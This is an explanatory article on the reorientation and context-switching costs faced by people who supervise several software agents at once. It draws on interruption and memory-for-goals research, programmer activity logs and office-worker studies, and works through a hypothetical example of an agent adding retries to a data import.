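# Task resumption and context-switching costs for people supervising several software agents

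## What it means to supervise several software agents at once

A software agent is a program that uses a language model and tools to carry out a task with many steps. A coding agent, the most common kind, reads files, edits code, runs commands and tests, and stops when it has finished or needs an answer. Since an agent can work for minutes or hours without help, one person, the operator, can run several and check each in turn. Each agent's run on one task is a session, with its own conversation and workspace. Each time the operator returns to a session, they have to work out what the agent was asked to do, what it has done since and what it needs now. An operator who rotates among three or four agents does this all day, far more often than someone who works on a single task from start to finish.

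### One switch, step by step

A developer has three agent sessions open. This example follows one in *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of a tool for monitoring parallel agents. The first agent is still fixing how a long list of support tickets splits into pages. The second has finished rewriting the message that users see when the list is empty. The third is adding retries to a data import command, and it has stopped to ask whether the program should skip a record that still fails after the last retry or abandon the import. The clock times and some of the details below are hypothetical.

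The developer launched the import session, saw it start sensibly and left it at 2:00. At 2:20 the agent stopped with its question. At 2:26 the developer, halfway through reviewing the empty-list message, notices the marker on the import window. Leaving the review takes a minute, because the developer finishes reading a file and types a line about what remains to check. Back in the import session at 2:27, the developer remembers asking for three retries, then scrolls back and sees that the agent has put the retry limit in a settings file, that the existing tests pass, and that the new code retries every kind of error, including malformed records that will never succeed. Most of the skipped records would be malformed, and one bad line does not justify abandoning an import of thousands of records. By 2:31 the developer understands the question well enough to decide. Deciding takes a minute,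 and so does writing the instruction to skip the record, log it and stop retrying malformed input. The agent is working again at 2:33. In Long and colleagues' version, a second question soon follows, about whether an import that skipped records should still report success, so the developer has to come back once more.

The vocabulary for this sequence comes partly from research on one person controlling several robots.

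| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The full record of an agent's messages, commands, edits and results | What the developer scrolls through from 2:27 |
| Absence | The time between the operator's leaving a session and returning to it | 27 minutes |
| Neglect time | How long an agent works acceptably without the operator's attention | 20 minutes at most |
| Reorientation time | The time an operator needs on return before a sound instruction or verdict is possible | 4 minutes |
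| Interaction time | The time spent deciding and instructing once oriented | 2 minutes |

Between 2:27 and 2:31, the developer regains situational awareness, which means knowing the agent's current state, what that state means for the task, and what is likely to happen next. Here, the agent has finished a retry routine and is waiting for an answer to a question. The routine treats records that can never succeed like temporary network faults. The agent will next write tests around whichever answer it gets, so a careless answer would become harder to undo.

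Nothing on the screen shows when an operator has become oriented. The developer could have typed "skip it" at 2:28, and the agent would have resumed five minutes sooner, but with the faulty retry rule still in place. Measured only to the first keystroke, this would count as the faster return. Some researchers include reorientation in interaction time, which is reasonable when they want to know how long a machine occupies a person. Measuring them separately is useful because better notes or displays might shorten the four minutes of reorientation but would do little for the two minutes of interaction.

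Operators can misjudge neglect time in a similar way. The agent ran for twenty minutes before it stopped, but if it wrote the bad retry rule at 2:08, it worked acceptably for only the first eight. An operator who judges by whether the agent is still busy will overestimate how long it can be left alone.

The line between being present and being absent is also less clear in practice than in the table. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects, then had them diagram how they worked. The developers separated monitoring, in which they read the agent's reasoning and followed its file changes, from waiting, in which they left it alone. The researchers had started from Thomas Sheridan's older account of supervision, developed for systems such as autopilots and industrial robots, which has no separate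 stage for waiting. Some participants used the wait to plan and start work for another agent, and one watched YouTube. Another alternated between reading and doing other things during a single run, and stopped the agent if something seemed badly off. That developer was absent for many short periods and had already read part of the trace before each one.

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent may finish, stall or ask for input at any moment, so a person who turns to other work has to keep watch over both that work and the agent. They interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily, one of whom said that a run might end in five seconds or in an hour. At 2:15, our developer is therefore reviewing the empty-list message while half expecting a signal from the import session.

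### Two costs that are easily confused with this one

Psychologists have long measured a "switch cost" in laboratory experiments. Typically, a participant alternates between two simple tasks, such as judging whether a digit is odd or even and whether a letter is a vowel or a consonant, and responds a few tenths of a second more slowly just after a change of task. The effect is reliable, but far too small to explain the time the developer loses. At half a second each, forty switches a day would take up twenty seconds, compared with two hours and forty minutes at the four minutes each in the example. The developer has to find out new information after a switch, while the participant already knows both rules by heart and only has to recall the right one.

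The other kind of lost time is the time an agent sits blocked before anyone notices. In the example, this is the six minutes from 2:20 to 2:26, which delayed the agent but not the developer, who was doing useful work throughout. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues described this as wasting the agent's time, and a participant in the study by Pu and colleagues reported missing the end of runs "all the time", even when watching for it. A louder signal could remove all six minutes without shortening the four minutes of reorientation. A tool that gets more work out of a set of agents may therefore have reduced only the blocked time, so an evaluation has to measure blocked time and reorientation time separately.

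### Faded memory and outdated memory

A programmer who is called away from a half-written function usually returns to find it unchanged, but has to recall the plan behind it. Research on interruption therefore treats resumption lag, the time from the end of the interruption to the first action on the suspended task, as the main drawback of leaving a task. In an agent session, the task keeps changing while the operator is away, so the operator's memory of it can be out of date as well as faded.

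The two faults need different fixes. A developer who cannot recall whether the instruction was for three retries or five can look at the original prompt. But suppose the developer correctly remembers that the retry limit was a number in the code at 2:00, and does not know that the agent has since moved it to a settings file. A reminder of the earlier state will not help, because the developer has not forgotten it. The developer needs to learn what the agent changed in the meantime.

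An operator's memory of an agent's work fades with time and with whatever else has taken up the operator's attention, but it goes out of date only as fast as the agent works. Because the agent was blocked from 2:20, a developer who went to lunch and came back at 3:20 would have forgotten more but would still have only twenty minutes of changes to learn about. If an agent instead rewrites a whole module in the three minutes it takes to fetch a coffee, the operator comes back with a fresh, confident and wrong picture of the code. This may well be more dangerous, since people tend to look things up when they notice they have forgotten them, and an operator who remembers the old code clearly has no such prompt to check.

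An operator can rarely read everything an agent produces. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents generate 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments, each about three quarters of an English word) per second, while the average adult reads roughly 5. Ten minutes of continuous output would take more than an hour to read. Real output grows more slowly because agents also wait for tests and commands, but the operator still has to choose what to look at before knowing what changed.

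In February 2026, the software developer Simon Willison, who blogs about working with coding agents, described a case in which both faults occurred. Willison could not find a feature that had existed the day before, and could not remember which branch, working copy or cloud machine held it. The code had been in a temporary folder and a crash had since wiped it, so remembering the location would not have recovered it. The agent could rebuild the feature from the session logs, which had survived.

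Work delegated to people also changes while the supervisor is attending to something else. In *New trend*, an early report on parallel agents, Gergely Orosz notes that a senior engineer who leads a team already follows two to five streams of other people's work, reviews the code from all of them and puts up with constant interruption. Orosz wonders whether such engineers will be "naturals" at running agents, having heard of nobody else who did it successfully. The comparison is fair, and it means that anyone who manages others already has to deal with outdated memory of their work. Agents differ mostly in pace. An agent's branch changes in minutes, while a colleague's changes over hours or days, so the team lead's habits may not carry over. Armin Ronacher, the creator of the Flask web framework, told Orosz about cutting back on parallel agents: "it's only so much my mind can review!"

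### How common the practice is, and how long the absences are

Nearly all professional programmers now use coding agents. In a JetBrains survey of more than 15,000 developers worldwide, 90% used agents at work at least weekly in May to July 2026, and 68% used them daily (*AI Coding Agents*, 2026). These figures do not show how many developers run several agents at once.

The nearest figures on how common parallel supervision is come from Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), which surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. In their current workflows, 69% reported using a single agent, 17% several specialised agents, and 16% several overlapping or coordinated agents. Of those using specialised agents, 85% worked with agents daily, compared with 77% of those using overlapping or coordinated agents and 54% of those using a single agent. These categories only roughly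 match parallel supervision. Specialised agents may pass one task along a chain, which leaves the person with one thing to follow, and a developer with three windows of the same product open might well answer "a single agent". The results suggest that parallel supervision was a minority practice in spring 2026, concentrated among people who use agents most.

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, recruited because they supervised several agents at once, and found that running three was the most common arrangement. Willison had six terminal windows running at one point in November 2025, all with the same instructions for six different projects, and called it probably a personal extreme. The developer Peter Steinberger, whom Willison quotes, ran between three and eight in a grid on one screen.

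There is good reason to expect operators to leave agents alone for longer as models improve, because an agent that can take on a larger task gives its operator less reason to come back early. The evidence is indirect. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's review of public models from November, reports that progress is fast and is becoming harder to measure.

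METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not the time an agent can act on its own, so it does not show how long an agent can safely be left. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At, say, five times human speed, an agent would finish ten hours of human work in two. Because the horizon is set at a 50% success rate, an operator who returns to a finished run on a task of that length should expect failure about as often as success. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the set of tasks it then had. The test tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas everyday work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the codebase. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares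 benchmark-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths are 33 times what the OpenAI data support and 41 times what the Google data support.

The time operators leave agents working varies widely. The waits that Pu and colleagues studied mostly lasted from 15 seconds to several minutes. At the other end, Park and colleagues quote a Reddit user who, after careful planning, has agents run "for days without interruption". Few people had gone that far by April 2026, when 63% of Stack Overflow's respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

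## How people forget and recover a suspended task

When a developer switches from one agent session to another, they have to remember what they intended to do next in the first, such as checking how the retries behave. Psychologists call such an intention a goal. In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) proposed that goals are ordinary memories, which people forget much as they forget other facts. Many experiments on interruption are based on their theory of how people forget and recover goals.

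Earlier theories held that people keep goals in a special memory store, modelled on the stack that computer programs use. In these theories, a person who interrupted a task to do a subtask put the new goal on top of the stack, and the old goal was still intact underneath when the subtask was finished. Altmann and Trafton objected that researchers had first used the stack for convenience, because it let them simulate complicated problem solving without also simulating forgetting, and that later authors mistook it for a fact about the mind.

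### Decay, competition and cues

In the theory, every memory has a level of activation, which determines how readily it comes to mind. Someone who stops to think "what was I doing?" gets whichever goal is most active at that instant. Activation depends on how often the person has called the goal to mind and how long the goal has existed:

m = ln(n / √T)

Here m is the activation, n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal, T is the goal's age in seconds and ln is the natural logarithm. While someone concentrates on a goal, n rises quickly, because the model allows one retrieval every tenth of a second. Once their attention shifts, n barely changes while T keeps growing, so activation falls, steeply at first and then more and more slowly.

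Decay does more harm because a fading goal competes with other goals. Old goals linger in memory after a person has finished with them, and a new goal can guide behaviour only once it is more active than the strongest of these. Making it that active takes a moment of concentration, but too much concentration makes the goal a stronger distraction later, when the person has moved on.

Altmann and Trafton tested this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a pile of discs between pegs and must repeatedly set aside an intended move to clear the way for it. They estimated that a new goal arose about every seven seconds, and calculated that concentrating on each for one to two seconds would work best. On moves that needed planning, players spent 2.4 seconds per goal, enough time to concentrate for that long and work out the next goal. The agreement is rough, but the prediction could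 easily have been off by a factor of ten.

A suspended goal is harder to recall than anything the person has thought about since. To become more active in memory than those newer goals, it needs a cue, which is something the person sees or thinks of that is linked to the goal and adds to its activation. The link forms only if the person has the cue and the goal in mind together before leaving the task, so the cue must be present both when they leave and when they return. The cue should also be linked to few other goals, because it activates those too. In the Tower of Hanoi, the discs can serve as cues. When a move uncovers a disc, seeing it reminds the player where they meant to put it.

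### A short and a long absence compared

The earlier import example can show the size of these effects. If the developer spends two seconds thinking "check what happens to bad records" just before leaving at 2:00, at ten retrievals a second, they retrieve that thought twenty times.

The short formula assumes that a person's retrievals are spread evenly over the goal's life. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, consider it reasonable for periods of up to a few tens of seconds, and for longer ones point to the fuller equation from which it comes. With the usual settings, that equation gives each retrieval its own age, t, and adds them up:

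m = ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + … + 1/√tₙ)

If the developer returns after 30 seconds, each of the twenty retrievals is about 31 seconds old and contributes 0.18. The total is 3.59, and the activation, which is the natural logarithm of the total, is 1.28. After the 27 minutes in the example, each retrieval contributes only 0.025, so the total is 0.50 and the activation is −0.70.

The model's default threshold is zero, and a memory with activation below that normally can't be recalled. Activation also fluctuates randomly from moment to moment, so recall depends on chance. With the amount of fluctuation Altmann and Trafton used, and ignoring competing memories, a single attempt to recall the goal would succeed about 99% of the time after 30 seconds and about 9% of the time after 27 minutes.

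However, another goal nearly always competes with the suspended one. Suppose that ten seconds before returning, the developer spent two seconds on the goal of reviewing the empty-list message.

| | After 30 seconds | After 27 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the import goal | 1.28 | −0.70 |
| Activation of the newer review goal | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Boost that a cue must supply to draw level | 0.52 | 2.50 |

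After even half a minute on the review, the developer would still be thinking about it and would need a cue to remember the import. After a long absence, the same cue might not be enough.

The equation also shows how much a reminder during an absence helps. If the developer thinks about the import for one second, 30 seconds before the long absence ends, the ten new retrievals raise its activation from −0.70 to 0.84. The chance of recalling it in one attempt, again without rivals, rises from 9% to 94%. These percentages are only illustrative because the settings come from a puzzle in which goals lasted for seconds.

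### The seconds before leaving

People usually get some notice before an interruption. The phone rings before the conversation starts, and the marker appears on the import window before the developer opens that window. Researchers call the time between the alert and the start of the interrupting task the interruption lag. In the example, it is the minute the developer spent wrapping up the review after noticing the marker.

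Trafton and colleagues tested whether people use this time to prepare without being told to. Seventeen staff at the US Naval Research Laboratory planned simulated tank missions with limited fuel and ammunition. Ten times in each 20-minute session, the computer switched them for about 30 seconds to a radar task, in which they classified approaching objects as hostile or neutral. Before each switch, eight participants saw a flashing pair of eyes and then had eight seconds with the mission still on screen but the keyboard and mouse frozen. The other nine had no warning. All participants talked aloud throughout.

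On average, the warned group showed signs of preparing for 13.5 of their 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 in the unwarned group. Some of their remarks reviewed where they had got to, but 62% were about what to do on return, such as cutting a tank's load below its limit. In 79% of cases they referred to something visible on the screen. People seem to know intuitively that an intention is easier to resume when it is tied to a visible object.

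Preparing for an interruption had limited benefit in Trafton and colleagues' study. In the first session, the warned group resumed about four seconds sooner than the unwarned group, but preparing took an eight-second pause. By the second session, the difference was no longer reliable because the unwarned group had become faster at resuming. It is unclear how they improved, but their improvement means that a lag measured on newcomers may overstate the time an experienced person loses, at least when the task and the interruption stay the same.

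In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton later studied the role of the screen in four experiments. They gave 96 students the same mission-planning task, with warnings of two, four, six and eight seconds. During the warning, half of the students could still see the mission and the other half saw a blank screen. The radar task then lasted 30 to 45 seconds.

The students took 3.8 seconds on average to make their first move after an interruption, compared with 1.9 seconds between uninterrupted moves. The difference was large and highly reliable in all four experiments. To remove reminders, the software moved the cursor to a corner and deactivated the window the student had been working in, so the difference may be somewhat larger than in ordinary computer use.

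The results for cues are weaker. Students who could see the mission during the warning resumed reliably faster than those with blank screens only when the warning lasted eight seconds. The difference was borderline at six seconds and absent at two and four. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate that a second or two of preparation should be enough. Oddly, longer warnings also did not make the students with cues any faster, but the students with blank screens seemed to get slower, perhaps because their minds wandered. A test across all four experiments was also only borderline, so these results support the theory's claim about cues but do not settle it.

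Altmann and Trafton also suggest that the lag may come from rereading the display and have little to do with memory. Their experiments could not separate the two explanations because the mission task had both a crowded screen and a lot to remember. If much of the lag is reading, remembering the old state better would help an operator little.

Monk's *The Residual Disruption Effect in Interrupted Task Performance* found that interruptions continue to affect performance after a person resumes the task. A resumption lag of 3.8 seconds, which ends at the first action, is therefore a lower bound on how long the disruption lasts.

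### How long the interruption lasts, and what it demands

If goals decay in memory, people should take longer to resume a task after a longer interruption, with each added second of interruption adding less delay. Early experiments found no such effect. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, gave two reasons. Earlier researchers had mostly measured performance on the whole task, which hides a delay of a second or less. Some had also used interruptions of 30 seconds or more, after most of the decay has already happened.

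Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people solving the Tower of London, a puzzle related to the Tower of Hanoi, returned to their goals more slowly after an 18-second interruption than after a 6-second one. More complex interruptions also slowed them down.

Monk and colleagues then traced the curve over a wider range. Students programmed a simulated video recorder, which takes a long series of small steps: select the start hour, click up to the right number, press enter, and so on. Every few seconds the recorder disappeared and the student had to follow a moving aeroplane with the mouse for between 3 and 58 seconds. The time to the first click afterwards closely followed a logarithmic curve:

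resumption lag in milliseconds = 1,032 + 189.4 × ln(interruption in seconds)

The delay in resuming the task was 1.2 seconds after a 3-second interruption and 1.8 seconds after a 58-second one. Most of the increase came early, and the curve began to flatten between 13 and 23 seconds. Errors in choosing the next step also rose, from 2% after the shortest interruptions to 10% after the two longest. The curve's shape matches the theory's prediction, but the evidence comes from eleven students and interruptions of less than a minute, and Monk and colleagues draw no conclusions beyond that.

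A further experiment varied what people did while away from the task. One group of 12 students looked at a blank screen, another followed the aeroplane, and a third listened to letters and judged whether each came earlier or later in the alphabet than the one before. The third group had to remember each letter, which left little room to think about the video recorder.

| Interrupting task | Average resumption lag | Increase per extra second away | Wrong next step |
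|---|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.32 s | 11 ms | 2% |
| Following an aeroplane | 1.61 s | 13 ms | 1% |
| Comparing letters | 1.79 s | 39 ms | 6% |

The resumption lag was longest after the letter task, where it also grew the most with the interruption's duration. The most likely explanation is that people with attention to spare kept reminding themselves where they were, while people comparing letters could not. Duration still had some effect when the screen was blank, so either these reminders cannot fully prevent memory decay or the students did not remind themselves very well. The aeroplane results are less certain because students in that group showed no reliable effect of duration, although the same task had produced one in both earlier experiments.

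*Measuring the after-effects of disruption on task performance* (2017) reports that interruptions of 30 seconds to two minutes harmed performance in reading, visual search and monitoring by different amounts. In monitoring, the task closest to supervising agents, performance did not change in proportion to the length of the interruption.

### Room for one set of intermediate results

The letter task points to a limit other than decay. People can keep many goals in memory at varying strengths, but they seem able to work with the intermediate results of only one task at a time. Jelmer Borst, a cognitive scientist, calls these results the problem state. When someone subtracts one long number from another in their head, the problem state includes whether they need to borrow from the next column. A task needs no problem state when the person can read the next step off the page.

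In *The Problem State Bottleneck*, Borst had people alternate between subtraction and typing, switching after every digit and every letter. Each task had an easy and a hard version. Only the hard subtraction required borrowing. In the easy typing task, the screen showed each letter as it was needed, while in the hard one, people had to remember a word and their place in it. Making both tasks hard increased time and errors by more than the sum of the increases from making each task hard alone.

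According to Borst, two tasks that each need a problem state, or set of intermediate results, have to take turns. At each switch the person stores one set and recalls the other, which takes time and can bring back the wrong set. If only one of the tasks needs a problem state, the person doesn't have to store and recall it at each switch. Later experiments on interruption supported this explanation, because the amount of intermediate information that the interrupted and interrupting tasks required was a good predictor of how disruptive the interruption was.

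The developer reviewing the empty-list message can glance at the import window to see whether the agent is still running without losing their half-finished judgement about the review, because the glance requires no intermediate results. To decide what to do with malformed records, the developer has to think about how the retries work, which errors are temporary and what a failed import would mean, and can't keep any of this in mind alongside the review. Two switches that take equally long can therefore differ greatly in how much of the review the developer still remembers afterwards.

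Writing down the problem state may also help people get around the bottleneck. When people subtract on paper, for example, they write down the borrowed ten so they don't have to remember it. The line the developer typed before leaving the review at 2:27 serves the same purpose, which is one reason to expect written notes to help.

### Attention that stays behind

Switching tasks can impair work on the new task as well as the one a person later resumes. In 2009 the management researcher Sophie Leroy used the term "attention residue" for the part of a person's attention that stays on the work they have just left. In two experiments, people who had to leave a first task unfinished found it hard to stop thinking about it and did worse on the next one.

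People put the first task out of mind when they had finished it under time pressure, but less fully when they had finished it without that pressure. Leroy's explanation was that a deadline helps people treat a task as closed, because it leaves less room to wonder whether they could have done it differently.

An operator supervising several agents almost always switches away from a session that is still running or only partly reviewed, the condition in which Leroy found the most attention residue. It is unclear whether delegation increases or reduces this residue, because Leroy's participants left work that would stay undone until they returned to it. Operators may find it easier to forget a task that an agent is completing, or harder if they suspect that the agent is getting it wrong.

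### Rotating among similar sessions

The theory was not designed for agents, but it can be applied to someone supervising three or four of them. Cues work best when they point to a single goal, and agent sessions tend to look alike, with the same terminal, the same colours and the same report that the tests pass. When three sessions all involve error handling in one codebase, the word "retry" will call up the goals of all three. The theory predicts that the operator will then recall the right goal more slowly, and will sometimes recall an instruction from another session. Sessions on unrelated projects would avoid this problem, but the operator would have to recall more background at each switch.

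The rule that a cue has to be present both on leaving and on return also predicts that the name of the session or the original request would make a better cue than a particular function on the screen. In the mission-planning experiments, the computer restored nearly the same screen after each interruption, but an agent's window scrolls. If the developer leaves at 2:00 with an intention attached to a function, hundreds of lines of output may have pushed it out of sight by 2:27. The session name and the original request stay in place, though the developer has to look at the chosen cue before leaving.

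The equation also implies that brief looks at a session during a long absence help, since each one renews the goal. Because of the bottleneck, this applies only to looks that require no real thinking. When no alert appears, an operator also has to remember to go back, which psychologists call prospective memory. Trafton and Harrison (2023), in *A memory for goals model of prospective memory*, extended the same theory to cover this more than twenty years after it was introduced.

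These predictions don't cover how long an operator will take to reorient, and scaling up the laboratory lags would not give a reliable estimate. If the curve for the video recorder held beyond one minute, a 27-minute absence would lead to a resumption lag of 2.4 seconds, and an eight-hour absence to 3.0 seconds. The four minutes that the developer needed in the example is a hypothetical figure, but nobody could read even a page of an agent's output in 2.4 seconds.

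The curve doesn't hold here because it describes a different activity. Someone programming a video recorder only has to remember which button comes next, and the display gives strong hints. The measured time ends at the first click, even if the person hasn't yet worked out where they were in the task. When people can no longer recall a goal, they can reconstruct it from what is in front of them. The time this takes depends on how much there is to read and how clearly it is laid out.

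Most importantly, the recorder and the tank missions stayed as people had left them. Every term in the activation equation refers to something the person already knew, so the equation accounts for forgetting but not for changes to the task while the person was away.

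## How long programmers and office workers take to resume

People in laboratory studies resume a simple task within seconds. Programmers and office workers return to larger tasks after longer breaks, and estimates of how long they need range from under a minute to an hour. The estimates differ so much partly because researchers start timing at different points. Some start when the person returns to the task, which is when reorientation begins, while others start when the person leaves, so their totals include lunch, email and any other work in between.

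### The first edit after a break

For programmers, the main evidence comes from activity logs. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2009), Parnin and Rugaber analysed logs from 2005 covering 85 programmers. Twelve worked at one company and used Visual Studio, and the other 73 were volunteers who used Eclipse. Both are development environments, programs for reading, editing and running code. The logs contain 4.5 million events, such as opening a file, jumping to another part of the code or changing a line.

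The recordings don't mark interruptions, so Parnin and Rugaber split each programmer's work into programming sessions wherever at least 15 minutes passed without an event. They thought the exact cut-off mattered little, because 98% of events came within a minute of the previous one. On a typical day, a programmer had two to five sessions of half an hour or less, plus a few longer ones.

This method produced 9,899 programming sessions. Of the 7,492 that lasted at least a minute, 5,175 included a change to the code. For those 5,175 sessions, Parnin and Rugaber computed the edit lag, the time from the start of the session to the first change to the code. A programmer who opens a file at 9:00, reads and searches until 9:12 and then types a line has an edit lag of 12 minutes.

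The edit lag was under a minute in only 10% of these programming sessions, and over half an hour in about 30%. Parnin and Rugaber had reasoned that if most lags were under a minute, breaks probably disrupted programmers little. They suspected that many of the longest lags came from debugging, which can take a lot of investigation before the programmer edits any code.

The Visual Studio recordings also show where programmers went before their first edit. In 7.5% of the 1,213 programming sessions with edits, the programmer made the first edit without visiting any other method (a named block of code that does one job). In another 10%, they looked elsewhere and then returned to the method they had edited last. In the remaining 83%, they made the first edit somewhere else. Programmers typically visited between two and twelve places in the code before changing anything, with an average of seven.

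| Time to first edit | First edit in the last method edited | Visited other code first |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 35% | 16% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 22% | 25% |
| 5 to 15 minutes | 23% | 22% |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 12% | 18% |
| Longer | 8% | 19% |

Programmers who resumed in the method where they had stopped were about twice as likely to start within a minute as those who resumed elsewhere. This fits the idea that a visible cue helps people recall a goal, since the half-finished method reminds them what they meant to do. The work may also have been easier, because someone who stops in the middle of a method has already decided what it should do. Even so, one in five of those who resumed in the same method needed more than 15 minutes, perhaps because they had to understand complicated code again or had come to doubt their plan.

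Programmers used other sources of information less often. They looked at a list of tasks or bugs in 9% of programming sessions, the list of errors and warnings in 9%, and the history of earlier changes in 4%. In three-quarters of the sessions in which they consulted tasks or errors, the edit lag was more than 30 minutes. Parnin and Rugaber thought these programmers were probably planning work or trying to fix a broken configuration. Either would explain both the lookup and the delay, so the long lags don't show that task lists slow people down.

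A third data set, from Eclipse users, suggests that programmers read task lists far more than they write in them. In October 2008, 10,311 people viewed their task list, 101 created a task of their own and 11 broke a task into subtasks. A tool that depends on people writing down their next small steps before each break would have had few users.

In an extended version of the study, Parnin and Rugaber (2011) added a survey of 414 programmers. Parnin's blog post *Programmer Interrupted* describes some of their habits. Some programmers deliberately leave an error in the code so that it won't compile until they have dealt with the unfinished part, but until then they can't easily work on anything else in the same codebase. Programmers compared the old and new code only as a last resort, because the comparison was cumbersome to read.

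### What edit lag can and cannot show

Edit lag starts at the right moment for studying reorientation, but it includes reading that the task would have required anyway. A programmer looking for the cause of a crash may have to read code for half an hour even if they haven't just had a break. The logs also don't show whether a programmer is resuming an old task or starting a new one. Parnin and Rugaber therefore describe their values as an upper bound on the time it takes to resume.

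Parnin and Rugaber don't report how long programmers spend reading between edits when they haven't taken a break, so their study doesn't show how much of a 12-minute edit lag is due to the break. Altmann and Trafton's mission-planning experiments had a comparable baseline, the time between uninterrupted moves.

Edit lag can also underestimate how long a programmer takes to resume, since they may correct a spelling mistake straight away and only then try to remember the plan. Nearly a third of the programming sessions longer than a minute have no edit lag because they contained no edits. In some, the programmer probably only wanted to read. Parnin and Rugaber also noticed "dabbling sessions" early in the day, when people moved around the code for a few minutes and changed nothing. If some of these people had failed to resume their work, the study left out some of the hardest resumptions.

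The 15-minute cut-off limits how far the results apply to supervising agents. A developer who spends three minutes on another task and comes back is still counted as being in the same programming session, while nights and weekends count as breaks. Since the software recorded only the development environment, 20 minutes spent reading documentation in a web browser also counts as a break, even if the programmer never stopped thinking about the task.

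In the import example, the developer's 27-minute absence would count as a break, and the four minutes of reorientation would be unremarkable among these edit lags. This comparison doesn't confirm the four-minute figure, because the programmers in the logs mostly came back to unchanged code. An operator's next step may also be an instruction or a verdict rather than an edit.

In a blog post, Parnin condenses the findings into a rule that programmers take 10 to 15 minutes to start editing after an interruption. This is plausible as a typical value. Among the Visual Studio programmers who looked at other code first, 41% had made an edit within five minutes and 63% within fifteen, so the median was between five and fifteen minutes. But the rule leaves out how much the lags vary, and it applies to all interruptions a delay that was measured after long gaps in activity. Parnin also writes that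 only 10% of programmers resumed within a minute when they were interrupted while editing a method. In the 2009 paper, that 10% covers all programming sessions with edits, and the figure for people continuing in the last method is 35%.

An older estimate is close to Parnin's. In 1998 van Solingen reported that developers at several software companies typically needed 15 minutes to recover from an interruption and spent about an hour a day dealing with interruptions. The 15 minutes is what programmers estimated in interviews, not a measured time.

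### Which interruptions keep people away longest

In *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (2018), Abad, Karras and colleagues studied what makes some interruptions worse than others. They took 100 interruptions from the task records of each of 17 professional developers at a Calgary software company and compared five kinds of work: architecture, programming, testing, interface design and deployment (putting software into use).

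Abad and colleagues counted an interruption as more disruptive if the developer left the task suspended for longer or took on more other tasks before returning to it. According to the memory theory in the previous section, both should make resuming harder. They did not measure how long developers took to resume.

By this standard, self-interruptions, where the developer chose to switch, were more disruptive than external ones for all five kinds of work. Switching to a different project also kept architecture, programming and deployment tasks suspended for longer, but had no reliable effect on testing or interface design. The researchers ran 80 tests of this kind, and 34 were significant. Chance alone would produce about four at the usual 5% threshold, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single comparison.

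In a survey of 132 developers, 81% said that external interruptions were more disruptive than self-interruptions, usually because they could not control the timing. If people mean different things by "disruptive", this is compatible with the finding that self-interruptions are worse. For example, a colleague's question can break someone's concentration at a bad moment but be over in two minutes.

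The survey also suggests why self-interruptions last longer. The most common reason for switching by choice, which 30% of respondents to that question gave, was being blocked on a task. A developer waiting for a missing tool or a technical fix will stay away until it arrives, however easily they could resume the work. An operator who leaves a busy agent is in much the same position, since the agent's run largely determines how long they have to wait. The longer self-interruptions are therefore weak evidence that operators would resume more easily if something else made them switch.

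### After an email or a message

Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, studied how people return to a task by logging the computers of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks, a total of 2,267 hours. The software recorded email and instant-message alerts, the windows people used and how much of each window was visible. If someone opened the email or messaging program within 15 seconds of an alert, they assumed that the alert had caused the switch.

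They divided what followed into two phases. The diversion lasted until the person returned to any of the programs they had left, and averaged 9 minutes 33 seconds for email and 8 minutes for messages. The resumption phase then lasted until the person was active in the suspended task again, defined as spending more than 15 seconds in the suspended program. When the person had responded to the alert immediately, this phase averaged 16 minutes 33 seconds for email and 10 minutes 58 seconds for messages.

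The resumption phase probably includes some reorientation, but its length doesn't measure reorientation alone. Participants said they had trouble restoring the context of a task, especially when it involved several programs. They also changed windows more than twice a minute during this phase, compared with less than once a minute before the alert. The logs don't show whether a change was part of a search for the right document or a quick look at something unrelated. After 27% of alerts, more than two hours of the resumption phase had passed and people had still not resumed work in the window they had been using. Trying to remember what they had been doing is unlikely to account for all of that time.

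The study is more useful on what helps people resume a task. Participants took significantly longer to return to a window when other windows covered more than three-quarters of it than when most of it was visible. Before leaving, they tended to finish the sentence or paragraph they were writing. Some left the cursor or a highlight as a marker, and some pressed "undo" repeatedly when they returned to see what they had last done. An operator can't use undo this way to resume work on an agent's session, because the agent made the latest changes.

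### Where "23 minutes to refocus" comes from

The best-known figure on interruption is that people need about 23 minutes to regain focus. It comes from research by Gloria Mark, a professor of informatics at the University of California, Irvine, but it originally measured something other than the time needed to regain focus.

Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind*, observed 24 managers, financial analysts and software developers at a company that provided computing and accounting services to bond managers. A researcher followed each person for about three days and timed every call, document and conversation to the second. The team grouped these activities into "working spheres", which are roughly projects. People spent an average of 11 minutes in one working sphere before switching, and 57% of these stretches ended in an interruption.

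People resumed 77% of their interrupted work on the same day. On average, they returned to it after 25 minutes and 26 seconds, having worked in 2.26 other working spheres in the meantime. As a rough calculation, 2.26 stretches of other work at 11 minutes each take 25 minutes, which is nearly the whole gap, so little of the delay could be refocusing.

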